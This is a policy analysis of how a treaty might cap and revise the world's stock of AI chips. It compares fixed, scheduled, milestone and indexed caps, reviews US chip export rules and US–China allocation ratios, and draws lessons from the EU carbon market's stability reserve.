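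Moving computing from research to customers still has an advantage over raising the cap, because it adds no chips that a government could redirect in a breakout. A company with 1 million H100e would need at least 320,000 more to give its customers the same increase without cutting its research computing.

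## Choosing between a fixed cap and scheduled increases

A fixed cap falls further behind need each year that demand grows faster than efficiency. A cap that rises on a schedule can keep up, but any error in the scheduled growth rate compounds. Since January 2025, the United States has included several kinds of limits in two chip export rules. It withdrew one before it took effect, and China seems to have received far fewer chips than the other allows.

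### Five paths for a cap

Negotiators have at least five options:

- A freeze holds the cap at the stock that exists when the agreement takes effect.
- A fixed cap with headroom allows a larger number, such as twice the starting stock, and never changes.
- A scheduled escalation raises the cap by amounts and on dates that the treaty sets in advance.
- Milestone steps raise the cap when countries meet a safety condition, for example when inspectors show in trials that they can detect diverted chips within a week. The treaty sets the size of each step but not its date.
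- An indexed cap follows some measured quantity by formula, such as the price of renting a chip.

The tables below compare these options over four years, starting from a stock of 1 and a need of 1. In the slow case, the need grows 25 percent a year, which is about what Goldman Sachs' token forecast implies if efficiency improves 1.8-fold a year. In the fast case, it grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently. The fixed cap is 2, and the schedule adds 50 percent a year, spread evenly over the year. Countries meet milestones after 18 and 42 months, and each milestone doubles the cap. The indexed cap always equals the need six months earlier. Each entry shows how far the cap is above the need (slack) or below it (a shortfall) at the end of the year.

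| Slow growth in need | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | –20% | –36% | –49% | –59% |
| Fixed at 2 | +60% | +28% | +2% | –18% |
| 50 percent a year | +20% | +44% | +73% | +107% |
| Milestone steps | –20% | +28% | +2% | +64% |
| Indexed | –11% | –11% | –11% | –11% |

| Fast growth in need | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | –60% | –84% | –94% | –97% |
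| Fixed at 2 | –20% | –68% | –87% | –95% |
| 50 percent a year | –40% | –64% | –78% | –87% |
| Milestone steps | –60% | –68% | –87% | –90% |
| Indexed | –37% | –37% | –37% | –37% |

If demand grows slowly, a fixed cap leaves the world 59 percent short of the chips it needs in the fourth year. At a demand elasticity of 1, the lost surplus that year would be about 30 percent of uncapped spending. A cap that rises 50 percent a year would instead end at twice the need. If the starting stock were 40 million H100e, near the top of the range for chips operating at the end of 2026, that cap would exceed the need by about 105 million H100e.

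With fast growth, every path falls short of demand. The fixed cap of 2 lasts nine months, compared with about three years in the slow case. The indexed cap does best, and its 37 percent shortfall would cost about 9 percent of uncapped spending. But it restricts growth very little, because it lets the stock grow 25-fold in four years. Dean's April 2025 forecast had the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year without any cap, or 26-fold in four years. Even at the 2026 pace of 2.7-fold a year, the indexed cap would only halve the stock that the world would otherwise have after four years.

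An indexed cap also has to track a measure that the cap doesn't hold down. If companies need 2.5 times what the cap allows, they can still use only what it allows, so a formula based on recorded use would never raise the cap. Rental prices would rise in a shortage, so an index based on them would avoid this problem.

Milestones depend on progress in safety, which need not keep pace with demand. In the slow case, the cap is 20 percent too low after one year and 64 percent too high after four. The later excess may do less harm than its size implies, because it appears only after inspectors have become better at catching diversion. The early shortfall is a bigger problem because high prices would put pressure on whoever decides whether a country has met the milestone.

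### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy as many as they liked, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could buy essentially none. For each other country, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, officials would presume approval of exports up to 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027 and presume denial above that amount. An H100 scores about 15,800, so each country's allocation was about 50,000 H100e.

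The country allocation was fixed, but other limits in the same rule were not. A country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the US government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a rising schedule for companies from these countries that passed a strict security review. An approved company could install up to about 100,000 H100e in 2025, and its limit would have risen to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. American cloud companies could put no more than 7 percent of their total AI computing in any one of these countries, so their limit worked like an index, growing as the companies did.

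CSIS argues that the allocations would have shrunk as chips improved. An allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 B200s, 13,200 of the newer GB300s, or an estimated 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The number of chips falls because each newer chip is faster and uses up more of the allocation, but the total computing speed stays the same. By Li's figures, a country that waited a year to buy might even have gotten about 1.8 times as much inference from the same allocation.

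Each country's share of a growing world total would have shrunk. The table compares the limits with manufacturers' cumulative sales: 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, probably 53 million by the end of 2026, and 135 million by the end of 2027 if annual sales grew 2.5-fold again.

| Limit | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 50,000 H100e | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
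| Doubled allocation, 100,000 H100e | 0.5% | 0.19% | 0.07% |
| Approved company, 100,000 to 320,000 H100e | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.24% |

The schedule for approved companies would have raised their allowance 2.7-fold in 2026, which matches, perhaps by luck, the growth in the world's stock that current sales suggest. The next increase was only 19 percent, far below any recent growth rate. Officials could have scheduled another 2.7-fold increase, but that would have meant committing in January 2025 to allow a single company more than 700,000 H100e.

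Every country in the middle group also had the same allocation, even though their needs differed greatly. CSIS notes that the group included India and Singapore as well as Yemen. The cap would have constrained Malaysia most. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. At about 1,000 watts per H100e, that half could hold around 1.7 million H100e, more than 30 times the country allocation. American companies would have owned some of those chips under their own limit, but much of the planned capacity was for Chinese tenants, including 628 megawatts that ByteDance expected to lease.

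Small orders were a possible gap in the rule. A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100e without a license and without counting toward the country's allocation. Thirty buyers importing that maximum would have doubled the allocation. A stock cap that exempts small holdings, as MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e does, needs a way to prevent exempt chips from adding up like this.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published soon after the rule, warned that the rule's chip limits could become obsolete as AI changed. A week after the rule came out, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download. Reasoning models raise the value of each chip used for inference, and a limit based on the computing needed to train earlier models would not have accounted for this.

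According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commerce Department announced on May 12, 2025, three days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. No country ever reached its allocation. The rule is therefore a useful example of how officials write a quota, but it provides no evidence about how a binding quota affects prices, investment or smuggling.

### The H200 quota

In January 2026 the Trump administration capped exports of some AI chips to China using a formula instead of a fixed number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets American companies apply to sell China some previously off-limits chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Total shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers have bought for use in the United States. The rule covers only chips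 that were already on sale in the United States and fall below set speed and memory limits, and officials still review each application.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculated how many chips the quota allowed from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s. If 85 percent went to American customers, a quota of half that number allows 850,000. Adding AMD's chips brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice the 390,000 that CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the quota would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by almost half.

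The quota was this large because the formula counts every H200 that American customers have ever bought. They had moved on to newer chips by early 2025, so their H200 purchases had nearly stopped by the time the rule appeared. A formula based on current sales would have allowed China very few H200s. The quota also depends on which chips the government approves, and CNAS calculates that it would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents if every chip the rule covers were approved, including the H100.

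CNAS warns against using the same model for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had sold about 8 million H100e of Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. If 85 percent went to American customers, the formula would let China buy 3.4 million H100e, more than China's entire stock at the time. The formula would also reward a seller for discounting older chips in the United States, because every two sold there would allow it to sell one more to China.

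Yet the quota will hardly grow, because Americans have mostly stopped buying the chips it counts. CNAS estimates that American computing roughly triples each year. A quota that stays near 890,000 will soon be small relative to American computing, so the formula works much like a fixed cap that was generous at first.

Demand exceeded the quota from the start. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that officials approved more than 879,000. The approved total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the ceiling, but the committee counts chips rather than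 H200-equivalents and doesn't break the total down by model.

Far fewer seem to have arrived. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs officials were telling agents that H200s could not enter the country, and Nvidia paused production while it waited for Beijing's approval. In November, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter. At roughly $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, that would be fewer than 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number officials approved. An estimate of China's stock based on the quota would have been far too high.

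### Arguments for a fixed number

The best argument for a fixed cap is that it stays where it is when countries can't agree on whether to change it. A scheduled cap keeps rising during a deadlock, even if new evidence suggests that AI has become more dangerous, and any country that benefits from the next increase can block an attempt to stop it. Someone who thinks slack does several times as much harm as shortage should want a deadlock to leave the lower limit in place.

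A fixed cap is also easier to enforce because it makes unauthorized shipments easier to identify. Once the cap is full, every delivery has to match the destruction of old chips with the same capacity, so an unmatched shipment is a violation. A schedule can make the permitted total just as easy to look up, by listing it for every month in an annex, but it also allows deliveries that don't replace old chips. If a stock of 40 million H100e is to grow by 50 percent in the first year, about 20 million H100e of new capacity has to reach data centers. Losing track of 1 percent of it would leave 200,000 H100e unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

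Scheduled increases also keep chip factories busy. Under a fixed cap, much of the industry would shrink or turn to other products, and a government that left the agreement would need time to rebuild the industry. Under a schedule, the factories making chips for the permitted increases would also be ready to make them for a breakout.

### Arguments for a schedule

Supporters of a schedule can reply that a fixed cap may not survive. As the shortfall grows, more companies and voters want their government to leave the treaty. A government with only half the chips it needs may not wait for a new round of talks, particularly if it suspects that its rivals are cheating. Increases promised in advance give governments a reason to stay.

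CSIS also expected some countries with few chips to respond to the Diffusion Rule by building their own AI industry outside American control. Some of the rule's defenders argued that its middle group didn't need much computing, because few of its members had been serious contenders in AI. CSIS replied that telling countries they can't win is very different from forbidding them to try. An international cap depends on the consent of such countries even more than an export rule does, so it would have to offer them some prospect of growth.

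Scheduled increases would also help investors, because data centers and chip factories take years to build and builders have to guess how many chips the law will allow by the time they finish. If chips last five years, a freeze at 40 million H100e would limit sales to about 8 million replacements a year, compared with sales of about 33 million in 2026. Raising the cap by 50 percent a year would allow net additions of about 20 million H100e in the first year, 30 million in the second and 45 million in the third. Sales would still drop sharply at first, but manufacturers could see when sales would recover and would have less reason to cancel factories.

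A schedule is weak because it writes a forecast into law. Suppose the median forecast is that the need for chips will grow 1.67-fold a year, with a two-thirds chance that the rate is between 1.1 and 2.5. After one year, the need at the high rate would be 2.25 times the need at the low rate. After four years, the need would have grown only 1.5-fold at the low rate but 39-fold at the high rate, a difference of about 25 times, so no single schedule can suit both.

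A fixed cap is also subject to this uncertainty, since it is a schedule with zero growth. If the need grows by a factor of g each year, then after n years a fixed cap is wrong by a factor of g^n, and a schedule that grows by a factor of s each year is wrong by (g ÷ s)^n. The schedule is closer to the need whenever g is greater than the square root of s. A schedule of 50 percent a year is therefore closer than a fixed cap if the need grows by more than about 22 percent a year.

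The newsvendor rule applies to the growth rate as well as to the starting number, so if slack does more harm than shortage, the cap should grow more slowly than the median forecast of need. If slack is three times as harmful, negotiators should pick the 25th percentile of the forecast, which in this example is growth of about 27 percent a year instead of 67. A negotiator who considers slack 10 times as harmful would choose the 9th percentile, where need shrinks by about 3 percent a year, so the cap would not rise at all.

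These calculations support a short schedule with modest increases. Two years of growth at around 27 percent a year would raise a cap of 40 million H100e to about 65 million. If the treaty then held the cap at that level until countries agreed to change it, a deadlock would still leave a limit in place. The Diffusion Rule's country allocations would have worked similarly, with officials denying further requests by default once an allocation ran out. The drawback is that two years is too short to reassure anyone planning a chip factory.

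### Dividing the growth between the United States and China

A schedule for the world total doesn't determine how the new chips are divided among countries. Letting every country grow by the same percentage would preserve the American lead over China, which Parrack puts at about nine to one. If both countries' allowances grew by 50 percent a year for four years, the ratio would stay the same, but the gap in number of chips would grow fivefold.

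Parrack considers the American lead in computing the main reason the United States can slow down without falling behind. American companies are only a few months ahead in research, and spies could wipe out that lead by stealing a model. The lead in computing is several years and is harder to take away. By Parrack's rough estimate, a leading American company with 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security.

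The lead also means the United States could run more AI workers than China. If China put half its computing into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack suggests using some of this capacity for defense, with several AI defenders for every attacker China could field.

The same arithmetic explains why China might refuse. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that makes second place permanent, and equal percentage growth would do that. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree. Such a threat might bring China into negotiations, but China could sign a deal under pressure while planning to leave it as soon as its own chip industry caught up.

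Negotiators could instead let the two countries' shares converge. The table starts with 9 units of computing for the United States and 1 for China. In every row except the freeze, their combined stock grows by 50 percent a year for four years, from 10 to about 51.

| Rule for dividing growth | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Equal percentage growth | 45.6 | 5.1 | 9 to 1 |
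| Convergence to 3 to 1 | 38.0 | 12.7 | 3 to 1 |
| Equal additions | 29.3 | 21.3 | 1.4 to 1 |

Convergence to three to one only modestly reduces the US stock, which grows by 43 percent a year instead of 50 and ends up 17 percent smaller than under equal percentage growth. China's stock grows by 89 percent a year because it starts with far fewer chips. If both countries kept growing at these rates, they would reach parity after eight years. At three to one, Parrack's estimate implies that the United States would still do research about 1.8 times as fast as China if each country pooled its chips.

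Inspections would become more important as the two countries' computing power became more equal. If one country had nine times as much as the other, hiding a tenth of the smaller stock would change little, but if the stocks were nearly equal, a country that hid a tenth of its own could take the lead.

### Whether China could use a larger share

A promise of faster growth is of little use to China unless it can get the chips. Growing 89 percent a year would take China from about 2 million H100e to 25 million in four years. Its industry ministry has a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030 (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second), according to OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030*. That is a fourfold increase over five years, or only about 32 percent a year. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, the target is about 10 million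 H100e.

Chinese factories are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumes high production by Huawei, rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Even so, it finds that Huawei's total computing power would fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 percent to 2 percent, over those two years.

A converging schedule would therefore require the United States and its allies to sell China chips that they now restrict. Without those sales, the actual ratio would stay much higher than the agreed three to one. The sales would also help inspectors, because imported chips are easier to record as they leave the factory than chips that China makes itself.

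Each side's willingness to accept a ratio also depends on what it expects without a deal, and those expectations vary widely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares computing installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets those firms rent computing from American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at about 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on how quickly China expands chip production. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 if it grows quickly.

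The Chinese government would see a permanent American advantage of nine to one in chips as a large loss if it expected three to one, but might see it as protection if it expected 17 to one. American officials would have the opposite reactions. The starting ratio is also in dispute. Epoch AI's shipment shares imply about seven to one, but its range for smuggled chips could put the ratio anywhere from five to nine to one. Both governments would have less reason to fight over this baseline if a schedule specified final shares instead of multiplying today's holdings.

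### The growth path in Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would let computing grow much faster than a schedule of 27 or 50 percent. Forethought's critique of the plan reports that the world's total would rise another 100-fold between 2033 and 2040, or about 93 percent a year. At that rate, the stock would grow about 14-fold in four years. If it matched the need at the start, it would end up nearly six times too large if the need grew by 25 percent a year, but would cover only about a third of the need if the need grew 2.5-fold a year.

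These totals show how much growth the plan's supporters would tolerate when inspectors can see what most chips are doing. They come from a scenario in which the two governments can change course as they learn more, so they don't show what a treaty should fix in advance.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also addresses the risk of permanent second place by making all AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. China would then have the same algorithms as the United States, whatever its share of the chips. But if Parrack is right that computing power increasingly determines the speed of research as AI takes over the work, shared algorithms would close only part of the gap, and China would still have reason to bargain over its share.

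## Writing rules for revising the cap

Any cap negotiators choose will turn out to be wrong, so the treaty needs rules for correcting it. Those rules could respond to prices, chip counts or a committee's judgment. The European Union has spent two decades trying out such rules on a carbon cap it set too high.

### When a quantity limit beats a price

A government that wants fewer chips in data centers can limit their number or charge a yearly fee for each one. If it knew everything about supply and demand, both methods could give the same result. Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* explains that under uncertainty, a quota fixes the quantity and leaves the cost uncertain, while a tax does the reverse.

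Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived a formula in 1974 for which of these does less damage:

Δ ≈ σ² × B″ ÷ (2 × C″²) + σ² ÷ (2 × C″)

His model concerns a good that society wants more of, such as clean air. For chips, the "good" is restriction, measured by the number of chips kept out of data centers.

- Δ is the expected gain from fixing the price instead of the quantity. If it is negative, a quantity limit is better.
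- σ² is the variance of the planners' error about marginal cost, which here means the value to customers of one more chip.
- C″ is how fast the cost of withholding another chip rises as the restriction tightens. It equals the slope of the demand for chips.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of withholding another chip changes. It is negative if each extra chip in the world's stock makes the next one more dangerous.

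Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″, so the quantity limit is better when marginal harm rises more steeply than the marginal cost of restriction.

Suppose the stock is near 40 million H100e, a chip rents for $17,500 a year and the elasticity of demand is 1. Each extra million chips then lowers the value of an additional chip by about $440 a year. If forecasts of need are typically off by 10 million chips, the planners' estimate of a chip's value is typically off by about $4,400 a year.

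Someone who thinks every chip adds the same danger would set B″ to zero, which makes Δ about $22 billion a year in favor of a fee. Someone who expects danger to climb steeply might think that each extra million chips adds $1,750 a year to the expected harm from the next chip. The first term is then –$88 billion and Δ is –$66 billion, so a cap is clearly better. The two methods tie when each extra million chips adds $440 a year to that harm.

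Past the first frontier-scale training run, harm probably rises less than in proportion to the number of chips, which would favor a fee over a cap. But the formula assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit, and the demand for chips and the danger from them are likely to rise together. Weitzman shows that such a correlation favors quantity limits such as a cap. Here, a fee would let in the most chips when they are likely to be most dangerous. If each additional chip adds the same amount of harm, a cap is better than a fee when every $1 of unexpected value in a chip comes with more than 50 cents of unexpected harm.

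A fee also has little effect on a government that owns its data centers, because the government would be paying itself. Weitzman thought planners would often prefer quantity limits because such limits are better for avoiding "very bad planning mistakes."

Countries may still disagree about the method. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, finds that when several governments act strategically, each one's best choice follows the original formula, using its own costs and benefits. That result requires the governments' uncertainties to be independent, but a surprise in AI demand would affect all of them at once.

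The choice between the two controls would not matter if planners could adjust either one continually and producers responded instantly. A cap therefore has less of a disadvantage when planners can adjust it quickly.

### The European carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hand in one allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EU Emissions Trading System*, governments based the first caps on estimates of what companies would emit, not on measured emissions, and issued too many allowances. A Harvard paper by Cooper puts the excess at more than 5 percent in the 15 older member states and more than 20 percent in the ten that joined in 2004. The price rose from about €7 a ton in early 2005 to above €30 in 2006, then fell to zero in early 2007.

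Governments nearly repeated the mistake for 2008–12. *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II* (Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues, 2006) compared the proposed caps with 24 emissions scenarios. With no carbon price, emissions fell below the total cap in a fifth of the scenarios, and at a price of €20 they did so in half. Neuhoff and colleagues also noted that models had tended to project emissions growth that never happened. The European Commission cut the total cap to 2.08 billion tons a year, 10 percent less than governments had requested (EWEA, *Commission sets tight EU carbon cap for 2008-2012*, 2007).

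That was still too high once the recession reduced industrial activity. The surplus doubled from about 950 million allowances at the end of 2011 to almost 2 billion a year later, and the price fell below €4, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Forecasts caused only part of the surplus. Companies could also use about 1.1 billion credits from abroad, equal to more than 60 percent of the 1.75 billion allowances they carried into 2013. Uncounted capacity, such as smuggled chips or exempt clusters, would weaken a chip cap in a similar way.

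The EU's emissions trading rules did not let the Commission react by making changes during a trading period (RegFollower), so the EU had to amend them to postpone the sale of 900 million allowances. When the Commission proposed a permanent Market Stability Reserve, it argued that lowering the cap faster would not fix the imbalance and would leave the market exposed to sudden changes in demand. The reserve began operating in 2019, more than six years after the surplus neared 2 billion allowances. If the need for chips grew 1.67-fold a year, it would grow about 22-fold in six years.

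The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out how the reserve works:

| Allowances in circulation at the end of the year | What the reserve does |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Withdraws 24 percent of them from future auctions |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withdraws the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
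| Less than 400 million | Releases 100 million |

The EU carbon market had 1,023 million allowances in circulation at the end of 2025, so governments will hold back 190 million from auctions between September 2026 and August 2027. Allowances in the market's reserve above a set threshold become invalid, and more than 3 billion have become invalid since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

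The formula has slowly reduced the number of allowances in circulation, which has halved since 2013, when it passed 2.1 billion (European Commission (2014)), although the count now also includes aviation and shipping. The campaign group Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) also counts allowances held in reserves and finds a surplus equal to 1.7 times the emissions covered in 2025.

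### Where the comparison with chips fails

Europe has tested a rule for withdrawing allowances because the European forecasts were too high. A chip cap might more often need a rule for releasing them, since most forecasts of token use have been too low.

The errors were also much smaller. When Neuhoff and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, projected emissions without a carbon price moved by less than 4 percent, while forecasts of the need for chips could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A band copied from the European reserve would be very loose for chips. The reserve's limits of 400 and 833 million allowances equal about 35 and 73 percent of a year's emissions. With a need of 40 million H100e, a band set at the same percentages would leave 14 to 29 million unused allowances in place.

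Europe's formula would be too slow as well. Its withdrawals happen 8 to 20 months after the year-end count they are based on. If need grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 1.8 to 4.6 times as large by then.

An unused carbon allowance is harmless until someone emits a ton with it, which uses it up, but an allowance to hold a chip lasts as long as the chip does. Slack under a chip cap can consist of actual chips, and canceling spare permits would not remove them.

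### Releasing a reserve when prices pass a ceiling

A treaty can combine a cap with a price ceiling. In this example, one H100e rents for $2 an hour when there is no shortage.

1. The treaty issues allowances for 40 million H100e and holds another 8 million in reserve.
2. An independent office publishes the average rental price over the past three months.
3. If the average is above $3, the office auctions 2 million allowances from the reserve.
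4. It repeats this every quarter until the price falls below $3 or the reserve is empty.

At an elasticity of 1, the price reaches $3 when the need reaches 60 million. If the need jumps to 80 million, the price rises to $4, and releasing the whole reserve lowers it only to about $3.33. Holding it at $3 would take a stock of 53 million. A larger reserve would make the price ceiling easier to hold but would weaken the cap. An unlimited reserve would turn the cap into a fee, because buyers could always get more at the ceiling price.

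The EU has written a rule of this kind for a second carbon market, which will cover road transport and buildings and will not start until 2028 (Agence Europe, *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve*, 2026). Under a deal reached in June, up to 80 million allowances a year would enter the market if the price exceeded €45 a ton in 2020 prices. That is four times the previous maximum, and the reserve holds 600 million (Brussels Signal, *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve*, 2026). A separate trigger applies when fewer than 260 million allowances are in circulation. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the size of that release would depend on how far the number had fallen below 260 million. Gradual release also reduces the incentive to cheat, because pushing a measurement just past a threshold gains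 very little.

For chips, the office would need reliable rental prices. CNAS used private indices, such as those from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, to show the 2026 rise in GPU prices. But owners use many chips themselves or rent them out on long contracts, so the open market is small. A company that wanted more allowances could bid up prices there for a few weeks. Chip owners who profit from scarcity could push the average down by reporting cheap deals with their own affiliates. The treaty could make both kinds of manipulation harder by requiring companies to report every rental contract and by weighting the average price by volume.

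Order books would be a worse trigger. CNAS describes how buyers placed duplicate orders after the pandemic to make sure they got chips, and how manufacturers responded by building too much capacity.

Even a price that no one has manipulated doesn't show why people want chips. A company buying computing power for capabilities R&D raises the price just as a hospital does. The office should therefore release allowances only if audited disclosures show that this R&D is within its limit.

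### Withdrawing unused allowances

A price floor, by contrast, reduces the supply of allowances when demand is low. Governments can auction allowances with a minimum price and put any that don't sell into the reserve, so they don't have to take back allowances they have already issued. Neuhoff and colleagues recommended this for carbon in 2006. They calculated that auctioning 10 percent of the allowances, about 200 million tons a year, would cover the range of uncertainty in their projections.

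If governments have already given allowances away, inspectors can compare the number issued with the number of chips installed and withdraw some of the unused allowances. Owners could respond by installing obsolete chips to use up their allowances. Counting only the chips in use would not solve this, since owners can run pointless jobs on idle chips. A very low rental price is a better sign of spare capacity, because someone would have to spend money to hide that capacity by keeping the price up.

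Withdrawal could also punish countries that can't get chips. If China had an allowance of 25 million H100e but could fill only 10 million, a 24 percent rule would take 3.6 million of the unused 15 million in the first year. China would see this as losing the growth it had been promised. A treaty could reserve the withdrawn allowance for China and return it when China had chips to install.

### Trading and banking

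Trading lets a country with spare allowances sell them to one that is short, which reduces shortages without raising the world total. It requires a shared registry that records every transfer and matches allowances to inspected chips. A country could cheat by selling allowances for chips it claimed to have retired but had hidden. Trading could also widen the gap between the largest powers if, for example, the United States bought up other countries' allowances. China would be unlikely to sign without a limit on how many allowances one country may acquire.

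Banking, or saving unused allowances for later, is more dangerous. Between 2005 and 2013 it let European companies build up nearly 2 billion allowances, and *The drivers of emission reductions* (2024) finds that the cap was often not binding as a result. Under a stock cap, if a country was allowed 10 million H100e but held only 8 million for three years, it would save 6 million chip-years. It could then hold 16 million throughout the fourth year, twice its previous stock. The rules would be permitting something close to a breakout, so a stock cap should allow little or no banking.

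### Scheduled reviews

A formula can't anticipate every change, such as a new chip design that makes the cap's unit misleading. A yearly review could examine the stock of chips, rental prices, tokens served and how quickly inspectors caught diverted chips in trials. The treaty would also have to specify how far one review may move the cap and what happens if countries can't agree.

Companies and governments have an incentive to skew the forecasts they submit. Weitzman points out that producers can distort their reports of hypothetical costs during planning, but can't hide the facts afterward if someone accurately monitors actual output and costs. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to what happened under the last cap than to projections for the next one.

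Who reviews the cap also matters. Weitzman gives the example of an executive agency that sets prices and a legislature that sets quantities. The agency would be more flexible than the legislature but might be more likely to give in to special interests. For chips, an expert office could handle small increases under the formula, while governments vote on larger ones.

### Late increases and mistaken ones

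Governments can raise a cap in a day, but companies need much longer to fill it. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, partly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. It estimates that building a very large data center with its power supply takes two to three years, although xAI built Colossus in 122 days.

Suppose the cap starts equal to the need, and the need grows 50 percent a year. At an elasticity of 1, the lost surplus after one year is about 7 percent of uncapped spending. If governments then agree to raise the cap and the additional chips arrive six months later, the loss will have grown to 15 percent. If the chips arrive two years after the agreement, it will have grown to 51 percent.

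A low cap would probably lengthen the delay. TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and CNAS says this drop contributed directly to the 2026 shortage. Manufacturers facing a legal limit on sales would have even less reason to keep spare capacity.

A mistaken increase lasts even longer. If chips last five years and owners won't give them up, 10 million unneeded H100e stay in place for five years. Owners may keep them longer than that when new ones are scarce. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centers because it can't get enough new servers (CNAS). Buying back 10 million H100e at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each would cost about $310 billion, though used chips should be cheaper.

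This difference favors starting low. Suppose next year's need is equally likely to be 40 million or 80 million H100e. A cap of 40 million risks a shortage until more chips arrive. At an elasticity of 1 and a rent of $17,500 per H100e a year, a six-month shortage would cost about $135 billion. A cap of 80 million risks 40 million slack chips for five years, or 200 million chip-years. The low cap is better if a slack chip does more than about $700 of expected harm a year. If owners could be made to remove the slack within six months, the break-even would be ten times as high, at nearly $7,000.

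The case for starting low depends on extra chips arriving quickly and on slack persisting. If the chips took two years to arrive, the break-even would rise to about $2,700. If growing demand also absorbed the slack steadily over those two years, the break-even would rise to about $13,500. Fast growth therefore makes a high starting cap less of a mistake, although the chips would still be available for a breakout.

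Small, frequent increases would keep the delay short. If the formula allowed at most 10 percent a quarter, a cap of 40 million H100e could rise 46 percent in a year. In the first quarter, factories would have to supply 4 million more H100e and about 2 million replacements. That is an annual rate of 24 million, less than the 33 million or so sold in 2026, so today's factories could manage it if they stayed open. Governments could also let companies build data centers with power but no chips, which would speed up legitimate increases but also help a violator who had chips to put in them.

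### Whether a low start would lose signatories

A cap that causes shortages in its first year may not survive long enough to be raised. Political pressure can build quickly, as it did on Europe's carbon market in 2026. The carbon price passed €92 in January and fell to about €69 in February, partly because of criticism from member states including Germany and Italy, according to *Signal without response* by the credit insurer Allianz Trade. Some politicians wanted to weaken the market significantly or suspend it (Energy Connects, *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices*).

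The EU has kept the system but is loosening it. The reserve can hold 400 million allowances before any excess becomes invalid, and in November the European Parliament approved raising that limit to 700 million (Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The Commission has also proposed halving the reserve's intake rate to 12 percent from 2028 (OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*) and issuing allowances into the 2040s (European Commission (2026)). Even an automatic formula lasts only as long as governments support it, and a country can leave a chip treaty more easily than it can leave the EU.

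The risk of collapse could outweigh the benefit of starting with a low cap. Suppose a low cap avoids 40 million slack chips but raises the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points. If a collapse would add 400 million chips, the two effects cancel out. Nobody can estimate the increase in risk well, but a negotiator who thinks it is more than 10 points should accept a higher starting cap.

A reserve makes a low initial cap easier to accept, since governments know when they sign that more chips will become available in a severe shortage. They should promise a number of chips rather than a maximum price, because a big enough shortage would use up any fixed reserve.
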